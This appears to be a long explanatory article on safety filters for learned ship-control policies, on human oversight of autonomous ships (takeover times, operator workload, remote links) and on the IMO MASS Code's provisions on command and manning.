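| Switch to backup | −0.05 |

The barrier function starts braking earlier and more gently than the predictive filter, and it needs less computing. But engineers first have to find a function that always leaves the ship at least one permitted command. This is easy for a ship on a straight course towards a shoal, but much harder for a ship among several others.

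### Filters for learned ship control, 2023 and 2024

Vaaler and colleagues tested their filter in simulation on CyberShip II, the model supply ship that Meyer and colleagues had used in 2020. The filter predicted the ship's motion 25 seconds ahead in half-second steps. Its weights penalised a change in thrust 100 times as heavily as a comparable change in turning moment, which favoured steering round an obstacle over slowing down. The reward included a penalty for the filter's corrections, which encouraged the policy to propose safer commands.

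According to the study, the filter kept the vessel safe without preventing the policy from learning, and it could also speed up training.

However, several features of the design weaken any guarantee of safety. The researchers made the safety limits soft, letting the program break them for a penalty so that it always returns an answer. They calculated the terminal safe set for a simplified ship model and advise checking it against the full one. The formulas also treat other ships as stationary after the 25-second horizon, at their last predicted positions. None of the constraints contains a COLREG rule.

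*Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) added this type of filter to a digital twin, a virtual copy of a vessel, and displayed the safe path the filter predicts. An operator could use such a display to see what the ship is about to do.

In 2024, Krasowski and Althoff went further and built the traffic rules into the filter. A checker identified the manoeuvres that complied with their temporal-logic version of COLREG, and the learned policy could choose only from those. They reported that the policy never broke the formalised rules or collided in simulated critical encounters. This restriction is stronger than including COLREG in the reward, because other rewards cannot outweigh it. However, the proof covers only the formalised rules and relies on both vessels holding their course and speed.

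### A filter that doubts its sensors

A safety filter needs accurate data about the surrounding traffic. Vaaler and colleagues gave their filter the exact position, shape and velocity of every other ship. A real ship has to estimate these with a tracker such as a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements and also estimates the size of its own errors. If the radar gets worse and the tracker is not adjusted to match, these error estimates will be too small.

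Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, address this problem for small uncrewed vessels. Their program compares each new measurement with the tracker's prediction. If the differences are larger than the tracker expects, the program makes its own estimate of the error and calculates a trust factor:

trust = 1/(1 + gap between the reported and re-estimated error)

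A gap of 0 gives a trust factor of 1, and a gap of 3 gives 0.25. During training, an experience with a factor of 0.25 has a quarter of the normal weight when PPO updates its value network. The policy therefore learns less from moments when its picture of the traffic was probably wrong.

The researchers tested the policy, still without a safety filter, in a simulated area 32 metres square with three to six other vessels, each 2 metres long. For three seconds in each run, they raised the variance of the measurement noise a hundredfold and delivered the measurements two seconds late, without adjusting the tracker for either change. The policy succeeded in 91.4 per cent of runs and collided in 8.5 per cent, compared with 79.7 and 20.2 per cent for standard PPO. Another learned policy, which estimated the noise in its training targets but not the tracker's reliability, succeeded in 86.1 per cent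 of runs, which was not significantly different statistically from the new policy's result.

A model predictive controller with COLREG rules succeeded in only 33.6 per cent of runs. It needed about 300 milliseconds to compute each command, three times the interval between commands, so the result is weak evidence of how a faster or better-tuned planner would perform.

The second part of the method is a control barrier function. An ordinary velocity obstacle rules out a velocity even when the ship has plenty of room to turn away. Zhang and colleagues therefore add credit for braking and turning:

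H = λχ × (sideways speed)² − (closing speed)² + braking credit + turning credit

Both speeds are relative to the other vessel. The factor χ grows with distance. λ shrinks when the other vessel's position is less certain, which widens the forbidden range. H must stay at or above zero.

The program treats collision avoidance as a constraint and COLREG compliance as a preference that the constraint can override. In head-on meetings and in crossings where the ship must give way, it adds some starboard turn to the learned command, then selects the permitted command closest to this adjusted one.

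With three to ten other vessels, the policy succeeded in 83.6 per cent of runs without a filter, 88.0 per cent with an earlier barrier function and 93.6 per cent with the new one. With ten vessels, more than in training, the success rate was 82.0 per cent with the new barrier function and 68.5 per cent with the earlier one. The new function took about 3.4 milliseconds per command, so computing time is no obstacle.

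The new filter hardly improved compliance with the rules, raising the share of head-on and give-way encounters that the ship handled correctly from 49 to 52 per cent. The test was demanding, since the manoeuvre had to be early, substantial and on the correct side, but a ship that mishandles nearly half of these encounters is not ready for real traffic.

In one run with ten vessels, the filter using the earlier barrier function had no permitted correction left after 2.7 seconds, and the ship collided with another vessel 1.2 seconds later. With the new barrier function, the filter intervened after 0.1 seconds and the ship passed the same vessel at 2.25 metres. Under the Code's scheme, a ship whose filter has no permitted command should probably enter a fallback state, but by then it may not have time. Designers could trigger the fallback on earlier signs, such as corrections that keep getting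 larger.

### When the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the ship outside a safety radius, but only when there is one other vessel, that vessel holds its course and speed, and a suitable command always exists. The other vessels in the simulations did hold their course and speed, so the failures must have had other causes, such as several vessels leaving no command that would avoid them all. In dense traffic, the program can also relax its barrier constraints for a penalty.

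Another limit is that the theorem guarantees only that the tracker's estimated distance, not the true distance, stays above the safety radius. Suppose another vessel appears to be 5 metres away and is closing head-on at 1.2 metres per second, and the safety radius is 2.2 metres, as in the study. If the ship can brake at 0.1 metres per second squared and is not yet turning, the braking credit is 0.56 and the turning credit is 1.25. Subtracting the square of the closing speed, 1.44, gives an H of about +0.37, so the filter permits the approach. If the true distance is 4 metres, H should be −0.56.

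The trust estimate does not help here because it acts through λ, which multiplies the sideways speed, and the sideways speed is zero on an exact collision course. The widening therefore helps only with near misses. A larger safety radius would help, as would calculating the braking and turning credits from the shortest plausible distance, but neither would reveal a vessel that the radar had missed.

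Errors in the ship model can be just as serious. The predictive filter changes commands as little as possible, which leaves little margin. In the shoal example, it starts braking only when the ship has exactly enough room to stop. If the ship brakes at 0.04 metres per second squared instead of 0.05, it needs 312.5 metres and overshoots the safety line by 62.5 metres. If it has lost a propeller and half its braking force, it overshoots by 250 metres.

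Designers can respond by adding a margin or by updating the model at sea. Vaaler and colleagues include a program that estimates the force of wind, waves and current from the ship's motion. A fault-diagnosis program could likewise signal to the filter that a propeller has failed. The guarantee would then depend on the diagnosis. If the program identified the wrong propeller, the filter could reject safe commands and permit dangerous ones.

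Other ships are the hardest part to model. The filter assumes that they keep a constant velocity, but a ferry that is moving at 10 metres per second and turns 30 degrees will be 125 metres to one side of its predicted track after 25 seconds. The filter can correct its prediction often because it solves its problem again at every step. Vaaler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large safety distance makes up for the assumption of constant velocity, which is plausible for a gentle turn far away but less so for a sudden turn nearby.

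A stricter design would allow for every move the ferry could make. At 10 metres per second, the ferry could be anywhere within 600 metres of its starting position after a minute. A ship that avoided that whole circle would be very safe at sea but might never enter a busy port. To enter one, it has to assume that other ships will behave reasonably, and its safety guarantee then depends on that assumption.

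### Good seamanship

COLREG includes rules that a program cannot check. Rule 8 requires any action to avoid a collision to show due regard for good seamanship. Rule 2 holds a ship responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. It also allows a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

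An officer may slow down near a fishing boat because such boats often turn suddenly when hauling their nets. No formula based on bearings and distances requires this while the boat is still on a safe course. Seafarers can recognise special circumstances that nobody has listed, whereas designers would have to add separate rules for fishing boats, sailing races, divers, and pilot boats about to come alongside.

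The designs partly address Rule 2. Krasowski and Althoff have a separate rule for emergencies, so their ship does not have to follow an ordinary rule when doing so would cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues let collision avoidance override the preference for a starboard turn. Both approaches reflect Rule 2 in allowing a ship to depart from the rules in immediate danger. They do little about the duty to take precautions beforehand, because the program has to recognise the need for them before its measurements show any danger.

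Designers can also restrict the ODD to open water with few ships, where special circumstances are rarer, or have the ship hand control to a person when it detects an unfamiliar situation. Restricting the ODD is more dependable because it does not rely on the ship detecting unusual situations, but it rules out the ports and straits where owners would most like to save on crew.

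## The case for human oversight, premise by premise

Handing control to a person helps only if that person can use it. Under section 8.7 of the MASS Code, crew members and remote operators in charge of a ship should be able to understand what its systems report, supervise those systems, verify their decisions "as appropriate", and override them if required. IMO adds that they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge.

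Two other sections set matching design requirements. Under section 10.7, software should give operators clear and timely information, let them check at any moment how well it is performing, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise the risk. Under section 16.5, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of that system, and immediate. An operator who can see the ship's position but not its next turn has much less than these sections call for.

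### Approving, vetoing and being on call

Suppose the learned policy on a container ship selects a 30-degree turn to starboard to avoid a ferry. If an operator has to approve each manoeuvre, the ship holds its course until the operator agrees. If the operator supervises and can veto manoeuvres, the ship turns unless the operator objects. If the operator is on call, the ship turns while the operator is doing something else, and an alert sounds only if the software detects a problem.

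The difference matters most when the operator does nothing. If an approver is inattentive, the ship keeps heading for the ferry, whereas an inattentive supervisor lets through whatever the policy chose, right or wrong. An on-call operator is never alerted to a mistake that the software does not detect.

Approval suits slow decisions such as voyage planning. Under the Code, a navigation system should not use or change the voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. But a policy that sets the rudder once a second would need 3,600 approvals an hour. For collision avoidance in traffic, a veto is probably the closest supervision a person can keep up.

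The usual labels hide these differences. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones compare several organisations' autonomy scales in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (2025). Their table puts a Lloyd's Register level called "human in the loop" in the same row as a DNV level for functions that run without human intervention. An owner's promise of a human in the loop means very little unless the owner also specifies what the ship does when that human fails to respond.

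The Code leaves limited room for operators to be on call, because they should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task. An engineer asleep in a cabin might meet this standard when a bearing is slowly overheating, but probably not when a ferry is two miles away.

### The argument

The case for keeping a person in charge of a learned controller has five premises:

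1. The controller will meet situations that its tests missed.
2. A person can recognise these situations.
3. The person can do so in time.
4. The person has working means to act.
5. The person prevents more harm than they cause.

To correct a controller's dangerous mistake, an operator must recognise it, have time to act and have the means to do so, so the share of mistakes corrected is the product of three rates. As an invented example, suppose the operator recognises 90 per cent of the dangerous mistakes, is in time for 80 per cent of those, and has a working link for 95 per cent of those recognised in time. The operator then corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68 per cent, of the mistakes. Almost a third get through, even though each rate seems high.

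### Situations that the tests missed

This premise is the easiest to defend. Even tens of thousands of simulated encounters without a failure cannot rule out rare failures, and the simulator may not include conditions its designers overlooked.

Experienced people forget things too. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 qualified masters, the officers who command ships, about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Nobody mentioned fire when asked for the most frequent reasons, but it was among the answers when they were asked about the most stressful call. A designer who compiled test scenarios only from answers to the first question would have left out fire.

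A ferry on one short route will probably meet fewer surprises after a few years, which is a good reason to start with short routes. But an owner cannot count on the surprises running out, because the route changes and the controller may too. A new type of vessel may start using the harbour, a construction barge may block half the channel, or the developer may retrain the policy, so that some of the old experience no longer applies.

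### Recognising the controller's mistake

The most useful evidence comes from the Shore Control Lab of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people supervise a simulation of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen were licensed navigators, and the other sixteen regularly played video games.

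The scenario imitates a controller's mistake well. The 8.4-metre ferry is crossing by itself at 3 knots when a boat comes within 40 metres. The ferry stops to let the boat pass, as its designers intended, but this leaves it in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots. The second boat hits the ferry unless the participant switches to manual control and steers clear with a joystick.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment. Each participant intervened twice, once after the automation had detected the problem and handed over control, and once when the participant had to detect the problem. The table combines the two papers' findings.

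| What the researchers varied | Settings | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor |
| Ferries to supervise | One in light traffic, or three in heavy traffic | Worse with three |
| Time until the collision | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse with 20, and the largest effect on takeover |
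| Warning or decision support | On or off | Worse without it |

The boats collided before the participant took over in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more. From these results, Cheng and colleagues built a probability model and estimated a 0.31 chance that a person supervising three ferries would fail to take over. This figure is rough because each combination of settings had only a few sessions. Still, it implies that even in this harder condition, about seven people in ten recognised that the ferry had stopped in the wrong place and took control before the collision.

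However, the participants had good reason to be alert. The researchers had asked them to keep watching the screens, and the hazard arrived within about half an hour, whereas an operator on a real night shift may wait months for one.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, made the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on those same people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People watching a display on which almost nothing happens lose attention within about half an hour. Their manual skills also decline without practice, but they have to take over in abnormal situations, which require more skill than usual. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023), expects this to happen in shipping. On long ocean passages, one operator will probably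 oversee several ships, seldom need to intervene, and lose both skill and "ship sense".

The NTNU results are weak evidence against the part of the objection about attention. Half an hour of monitoring made participants bored but hardly affected their performance, and Cheng and colleagues found that boredom mattered only in combination with the time available. But a conventional watch lasts four hours, and a single-session experiment cannot measure how a skill fades over a year. The gamers' good performance is also not a reason for owners to replace navigators with them, because the task required a quick reaction in a canal, whereas a navigator's experience is more useful for judging what a fishing boat will do next.

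Operators ashore also have to rely on the ship's own sensors to see its surroundings. Palbar Misas and colleagues point out that they depend entirely on data and connectivity, and may have nobody aboard to confirm what is happening. If an attacker feeds the ship a false satellite position, the policy and the operator will both get a chart that shows the ship safely in its channel. Someone on the bridge might notice the error by looking out of the window and seeing the buoy on the wrong side.

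The remedy is to give operators information that the policy did not use or has already simplified. On a chart, a tug and its barge may look like two separate vessels with open water between them, but a camera image would show the lights from which any navigator would know there is a towline. Operators should therefore have the raw images and sound alongside the software's interpretation of them.

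People on board can also misjudge the situation. In 2015 a car carrier and a ferry collided in the River Humber after the car carrier's pilot became disoriented. Palbar Misas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of relative motion and a bridge design that restricted his view.

Designers are working on the displays. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation that NTNU researchers designed over seven rounds to give operators a sense of presence on the vessel. Careful design should help, but the number of rounds doesn't measure how many more hazards an operator will catch. Training could do more than display design to counter fading skills. A centre could insert simulated failures into quiet watches, much as airports insert images of fake weapons among the scans that baggage screeners check.

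### Eight minutes to a collision

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each. They close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. If one of them detects the other at 4 nautical miles, a collision is 8 minutes away.

The turn itself uses up much of that time. Suppose the ship turns 60 degrees to starboard at half a degree per second without losing speed, while the other ship holds its course. To pass a mile apart, the turning ship has to begin 5 minutes before the collision would happen; to pass half a mile apart, 3 minutes before. That leaves 3 and 5 minutes respectively to raise the alert, understand the situation and decide.

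The masters Wróbel and colleagues surveyed estimated that in an emergency they need 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand enough to decide. In their most stressful calls, they had taken 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available, almost exactly the time available in this example. But nine of the 47 said they would need 5 minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was 10.

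Wróbel and colleagues also cite studies that put the time needed to take over at 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. The table applies these figures to the head-on meeting, allowing 30 seconds each for the alert and the decision.

| Who takes over | Time to reach the controls and understand | Turn begins before the collision | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator already at the screen | 20 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 1.4 miles |
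| Master on call, average | 3.1 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 0.7 miles |
| Master on call, slower | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.25 miles |
| Master on call, slowest | 10 minutes | Never | Collision |

If fog or a poor radar echo delays detection until the target is 2 miles away, the operator at the screen can still pass about 0.4 miles clear, but the average master would be too late, giving the order a few seconds after the collision.

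These times are self-reported by a small group, and a remote operator might need more or less time. An operator ashore doesn't have to climb stairs to the bridge, but the masters arrived to find a colleague who could explain the problem. In 37 of the most stressful cases, they rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 and ineffective in only one. They rated the bridge alarms as effective in 18 and ineffective in 11. On a ship without an officer of the watch, the person taking over has only the alarms and displays.

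Raising the alert earlier, at 8 miles, would allow 16 minutes, enough for nearly everyone in the survey. It would also cause more unnecessary calls, because most ships on a collision course at 8 miles will have resolved the conflict by 4 miles, and an operator who gets ten needless calls a night will answer later ones more slowly. Slowing down adds little time. If the ship drops to 10 knots as soon as it detects the other at 4 miles, and the other keeps to 15 knots, the time increases from 8 minutes to only 9.6.

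An early alert also requires software that can detect the problem. A policy that turns the ship the wrong way although its inputs are normal may trigger no alert, and the operator can then start to respond only when the ship visibly begins to swing. A display of the planned track would let a supervising operator object before the turn, but it would not help an on-call operator who is not looking at it.

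The premise that a person has time to intervene therefore holds fairly well for an attentive operator in open water. For a person on call, it depends on early detection and a reliable alert. In a canal or harbour entrance, where there may be 20 seconds to act, a person cannot be the main protection against a collision.

### A link, a working override and a free operator

A remote operator needs a connection to the ship. Under the Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the most important data should go first when capacity drops. Operators should know the state of the connection, which systems they can control, and where the ship is currently being controlled from.

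The link's average availability can mislead, because links tend to fail when the ship is in trouble. Suppose the link works 99 per cent of the time, half of the ship's emergencies begin with a blackout, and one blackout in five also disables the antenna. The link would then be down in about 11 per cent of emergencies instead of 1 per cent. Palbar Misas and colleagues cite a European project, MOSES, in which cyber-attacks and connectivity problems made up 43 per cent of the causal factors that analysts identified for losses of autonomous ships. The analysts imagined these factors rather than drawing them from accidents, but the share indicates where they saw weaknesses.

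At sea, a delay in the link matters less than losing it. A command sent through a geostationary satellite and its confirmation take about half a second in total, plus whatever the networks add. A ship at 15 knots moves 4 metres in that half second, which makes no difference to an order to turn 60 degrees. The delay matters more to someone steering by joystick next to a quay, because the swing they are correcting has already changed. Remote operators should therefore order courses and speeds where they can, and leave the rudder to a controller on board.

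A person can have a working link, or be standing on the bridge, and still not have control. In August 2017, near Singapore, the crew of the US destroyer John S. McCain unknowingly moved steering control to another console on the same bridge and believed they had lost steering. The ship veered into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died. The Code addresses this kind of accident by requiring that only one place can control a ship at a time, and that the ship and the operations centre both clearly indicate which one.

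Two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025 also raise the question of what operators could do. According to a Reuters report that August, one boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat on tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with knowledge of the accidents blamed both on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and separately supplied autonomy software.

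People were supervising both tests and did not prevent either accident. It is unclear whether anyone sent a stop command, or how many seconds they had to do so. If the failure was between the autonomy software and the engine controls, a stop command sent along the same path might also have failed. That is a good reason for the Code's requirement that an override be independent of the system it controls.

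### One operator, several ships

Remote operation saves more money if one person can look after several ships, but that person may then be busy when a ship needs help. If one operator has six ships, and each needs attention a twelfth of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is (11/12)^6, or 0.593. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 1/12 × (11/12)^5, or 0.324. Two or more therefore need attention at once about 8 per cent of the time, or about two hours a day.

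When a ship needs the operator, the chance that at least one of the other five also does is 35 per cent, which is higher than the 8 per cent figure. With three ships instead of six, that chance is 16 per cent.

A second operator for the same six ships would cut the time with too few operators to about 1 per cent, assuming that the ships get into difficulty independently. But a fog bank or a shared software fault can affect all six at once. If such events put them all in difficulty for just 1 per cent of the time, the time with too few operators doubles to about 2 per cent. Ships that sail the same waters with the same policy are the most likely to need help together, and an owner would also most naturally assign them to one operator.

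The Code sets no maximum number of ships. Under its provisions, operators should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. An authority that approved a centre for one ship may need to review its assumptions when the owner adds a second.

In practice, remote centres still supervise few ships at once. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian company's operations centre supervised three ships at once for the first time in a trial with Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese. In the NTNU experiment, people did worse with three ferries than with one, but the traffic was also heavier, which may explain part of the difference. A Leiden student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, set out to compare people monitoring one, three and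 six vessels because there was so little research on the question. With 13 participants in three groups, it could hardly settle the matter, and nobody has yet shown that one person can safely oversee six ships in traffic.

### What the 80 per cent figure leaves out

Arguments for taking people off ships often begin with the claim that human error causes about 80 per cent of accidents at sea. Wróbel traced the claim through the literature in *Searching for the Origins of the Myth* (2021) and found the support for it weak.

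Even an accurate figure of 80 per cent would not show that removing people makes ships safer, because accident statistics leave out the dangerous situations that crews resolve. Suppose that in one year bad weather, broken equipment and other ships create 920 dangerous situations, and crews resolve 900 of them. The other 20 end in accidents, and the crews' own errors cause another 80, so human error accounts for 80 of the 100 accidents. Without crews, those 80 would disappear, but whatever replaced the crews would have to resolve 820 of the 920 dangerous situations, or 89 per cent, just to keep the number of accidents at 100.

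Near-miss reports do contain some of them, and in the reports Eriksen analysed, crews had discovered far more of the dangerous events than they had caused. Automation also moves human error more than it removes it. For example, a developer may leave tugs with barges out of the simulator.

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) reviewed 100 accident reports and judged whether each accident would have happened to an unmanned ship, and how it would have ended. They expected fewer collisions and groundings. But when an accident did happen, especially a fire or another accident unrelated to navigation, they expected much worse consequences because nobody would be aboard to respond. These are judgements about ships that scarcely existed at the time, though they agree with what Eriksen found about repairs.

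Neither study shows whether a given controller does better with an overseer than without one, which is the question behind the fifth premise. The NTNU experiment cannot show this either, because every session would have ended in a collision if the participant had done nothing, so an intervention could hardly make matters worse. Measuring the harm that overseers do would require sessions in which the automation was right and the operator was tempted to interfere. A good test would be a ship that is turning correctly to avoid a vessel the operator has not noticed.

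### On board, ashore and on call

Where the person sits changes which premises are weakest.

| | Watching on board | On call on board | Watching one ship from ashore | Watching several ships from ashore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can see, hear and smell beyond the sensors | Yes | After reaching the bridge | No | No |
| Depends on an alert | Partly | Entirely | Partly | Mostly |
| Likely time to take over | Seconds | About 3 minutes, sometimes 5 to 10 | Probably under a minute | Longer when another ship needs help |
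| Depends on the link | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can make repairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

On-call oversight works better for machinery than for navigation. Many machinery faults develop over an hour or more, and an engineer who arrives after ten minutes can still close a valve. An engineer on call ashore has as much time but cannot do physical work on the ship.

For collision avoidance, an attentive operator ashore is probably better than a master asleep on board, as long as the communications link works. The operator can respond sooner, and the centre can replace a tired operator every few hours, which a ship with a crew of three cannot do. Much of this advantage disappears if the operator is monitoring six ships.

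### The case against oversight

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) treat the operator as a factor that influences safety, and stress the choice of how to divide functions between people and machines. Their reasoning, taken further than they may intend, leads to a serious argument against oversight, because as the controller improves, an overseer adds less benefit but does not necessarily do less harm.

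Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in one encounter in 100 and the operator corrects 68 per cent of these mistakes, as in the earlier example. In 10,000 encounters, the operator prevents 68 failures. If the operator also causes one failure in those 10,000 encounters by interfering with a correct manoeuvre, oversight is clearly worth having.

If the controller makes a mistake only once in 10,000 encounters, the operator prevents an average of 0.68 failures in that many encounters and still causes one, so the ship would be safer without the veto. The operator will probably also correct fewer than 68 per cent of the controller's mistakes because, by Bainbridge's reasoning, people lose the skill to intervene when they rarely need to use it.

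A designer who counts the operator as a layer of protection may also leave out another layer, such as an independent automatic stop. If the operator has only 20 seconds to respond and two other ships to watch, the ship has one layer fewer than its safety documents list.

This argument is sound, but it depends on a very reliable controller, which has been hard to find. Even the policies that Müller and colleagues trained on counterexamples broke the give-way rule in about one encounter in ten. At that rate, an overseer with enough time would have to make mistakes very often to do net harm. Before an owner removes the veto, the developer should have to show that the controller is reliable enough for the veto to do more harm than good, which takes tens of thousands of convincing trials.

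Designers can also reduce the harm without removing the operator. A safety filter could check the operator's order as well as the policy's command, and warn if the ordered turn would cross the bow of a ship the operator has overlooked. The filter should only warn, because if it could block the order, the operator would no longer have an independent override.

If controllers do become that reliable, a person would still be useful for decisions that take hours instead of seconds. Suppose ten ferries share a policy, and one of them passes between a tug and its barge, narrowly missing the towline. The other nine have the same flaw. Someone ashore who reads the report that evening can order all ten to stay away from tugs until the developer has retrained the policy. That person doesn't need to react quickly or steer the ferries remotely, and if the order proves unnecessary, the ferries lose only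 a few minutes per crossing.

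## Law, command and manning

An order to keep ten ferries away from tugs works only if it comes from someone with authority over each ferry, and on a ship that person is the master. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every country to put a qualified master and officers in charge of each ship on its register. IMO wrote the MASS Code to supplement its safety treaties, which still bind every ship they cover.

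### What the Code covers

The Code is voluntary. Its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall", and the resolution adopting it only invites governments to put it into effect. A government can still make it binding on its own ships through national law. Parts I and II, which include command and manning, are prescriptive. Only Part III, on functions such as navigation and fire protection, sets goals that designers may reach in different ways, although IMO calls the Code goal-based.

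Chapter 2 limits the Code to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea, and to their remote operations centres. In practice, the ships covered are those of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. The Code does not apply to passenger ferries. It also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service, and therefore the US Navy's uncrewed vessels.

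Marit, Yara Birkeland and Zhi Fei each sail between ports in a single country, so the Code does not cover them unless their governments choose to apply it. IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. For now, the Code may mainly serve as a model for national rules.

The Code is voluntary and cannot suspend the SOLAS treaty, but SOLAS itself lets the flag state (the country where a ship is registered) grant exemptions and accept arrangements as effective as the prescribed ones. An owner who relies on the Code to meet a SOLAS requirement in a different way should have this recorded on the ship's SOLAS certificates.

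### Adoption in 2030, entry into force in 2032

Under IMO's revised road map, the Maritime Safety Committee is to adopt a mandatory version of the Code in 2030, along with a new chapter XVI of SOLAS, and both are to take effect on 1 January 2032. According to IMO (2026), work on the mandatory text is to start in 2028 and adoption is to follow by 1 July 2030. Press accounts differ on when the Code becomes mandatory because some give the year of adoption and others the year it takes effect.

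According to the IMO, several delegations called the 2032 date for the mandatory Code unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The road map includes a review of whether the Code is mature enough, and the committee could postpone the Code at that point.

In the meantime, an "experience-building phase" is to collect data on how the voluntary Code works. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the committee is due to do so at its December 2026 session. South Korea has proposed three stages modelled on IMO's earlier work on ballast water, and Japan has proposed a standard feedback form. One Sea, an association of companies in autonomous shipping, wants strict deadlines and a record of obstacles to new technology.

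This phase could produce evidence on learned controllers that sea trials cannot. Twenty ships that each meet ten others a day would have 73,000 encounters in a year, enough for about seven failures at a rate of one in 10,000. But the other ship often gets out of the way, so a reporting form that covers only accidents would miss most of those failures. The form should also cover the number of encounters, operator interventions and the policy version.

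### One master at a time

Under section 14.2.1, one human master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whether a person or an automated system is steering. The master may be aboard or in a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Different masters may take turns during a voyage. IMO also wants owners to preserve the master's "overriding authority", the long-standing principle that the master makes the final decision on safety.

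A master at sea stays in command while asleep because the officers keep the watch, but a master ashore may go home after eight hours. The owner can then either leave that master in command on call, with access to the ship's alerts at all times, as the Code expects, or hand command to the next shift. Handing over every eight hours would mean 41 changes of command on a 14-day voyage. If vital information were lost in one handover in 1,000, this would happen on about 4 per cent of voyages. Watchkeepers on a conventional ship change even more often, but the same master usually stays in command throughout the voyage.

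Because the master must stay aboard while any crew are aboard, the master cannot move ashore before the rest of the crew. Under the plan for the three Norwegian ships that share a chief engineer, the captain moves ashore last, which would comply with this rule if nobody else remained aboard.

### A technician comes aboard

Suppose the satellite antenna fails on an uncrewed container ship, and a technician goes out by boat to repair it. IMO classifies people aboard for maintenance as "third parties", along with pilots and people in distress. But the rule on command applies when there are "crew or persons on board", with no exception for third parties. Read literally, the rule requires a qualified master to board with the technician and take over command from the master ashore.

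This requirement is a minor expense in port and a serious one 200 miles out. It makes sense for a technician inside a machinery space, who depends on someone nearby to stop the ship or organise an escape. But the same wording would require a master aboard whenever a pilot boards, although pilots normally advise a master standing next to them.

The rule cannot work for a rescue. A ship that finds six people in a life raft cannot wait for a master to arrive, because SOLAS imposes a binding duty to rescue them. IMO evidently expected the master to be ashore during some rescues, since it wants rescued people to be able to talk to the operations centre. Applying the rule only to visits that an owner can plan would be sensible, but the text doesn't make this distinction. The owner and the flag state should therefore agree in the concept of operations what happens when technicians, pilots and survivors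 come aboard.

### A handover in mid-ocean

Suppose a centre in Bergen hands the ship over to a centre in Halifax halfway across the Atlantic. Section 18.2.5 requires that the ship is never without control during the transfer and never controlled from two places at once. The new master should also have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship before taking responsibility. A planned handover should therefore wait until no other ship is close.

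A lost message can still cause confusion over who controls the ship. If the Bergen centre offers control and the Halifax centre accepts, but the link fails before the acceptance reaches Bergen, both centres will believe they have control. If Bergen instead gave up control as soon as it sent the offer, a lost offer would leave nobody in control. Extra confirmations do not solve this, because the last one can always get lost.

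One remedy is to keep a log on the ship that determines which centre has control. The ship follows Bergen's commands until it has logged Halifax's acceptance, and then follows only Halifax's. Operators who cannot see the log know that their centre may not have control, and can telephone the other centre.

The log shows who has control, but not who is responsible. IMO does not specify when command passes, so the owner's procedures should, preferably by tying the transfer to the same log entry. Otherwise investigators may be unable to tell who was master when the ship made a wrong turn. IMO reports that the committee also decided that, for now, the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. It therefore remains unclear how much a master ashore can leave to an assistant.

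### One master for several ships

Each ship should have only one master at a time. No provision limits a master to one ship, but IMO says that in an emergency "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

If a master commands six ships and one catches fire, that master has to concentrate on the fire, and the other five need another master who can get to know them quickly. The same happens if the master goes out to join a technician aboard one of the ships. The owner therefore needs at least one more master within reach who already knows all six. The flag state should ask to see this arrangement tested, because a relief master who has never seen the ships offers little protection in the first ten minutes.

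### How many people, and where

A minimum safe manning document lists the people a ship must have to sail. Section 5.9 requires one for the ship and one for each centre that operates it. Together, the documents specify which jobs are aboard and which are ashore. The flag state should consider fatigue, hours of rest, and the workload in normal operation, degraded states, fallback states and emergencies. It can also require some tasks to stay on board.

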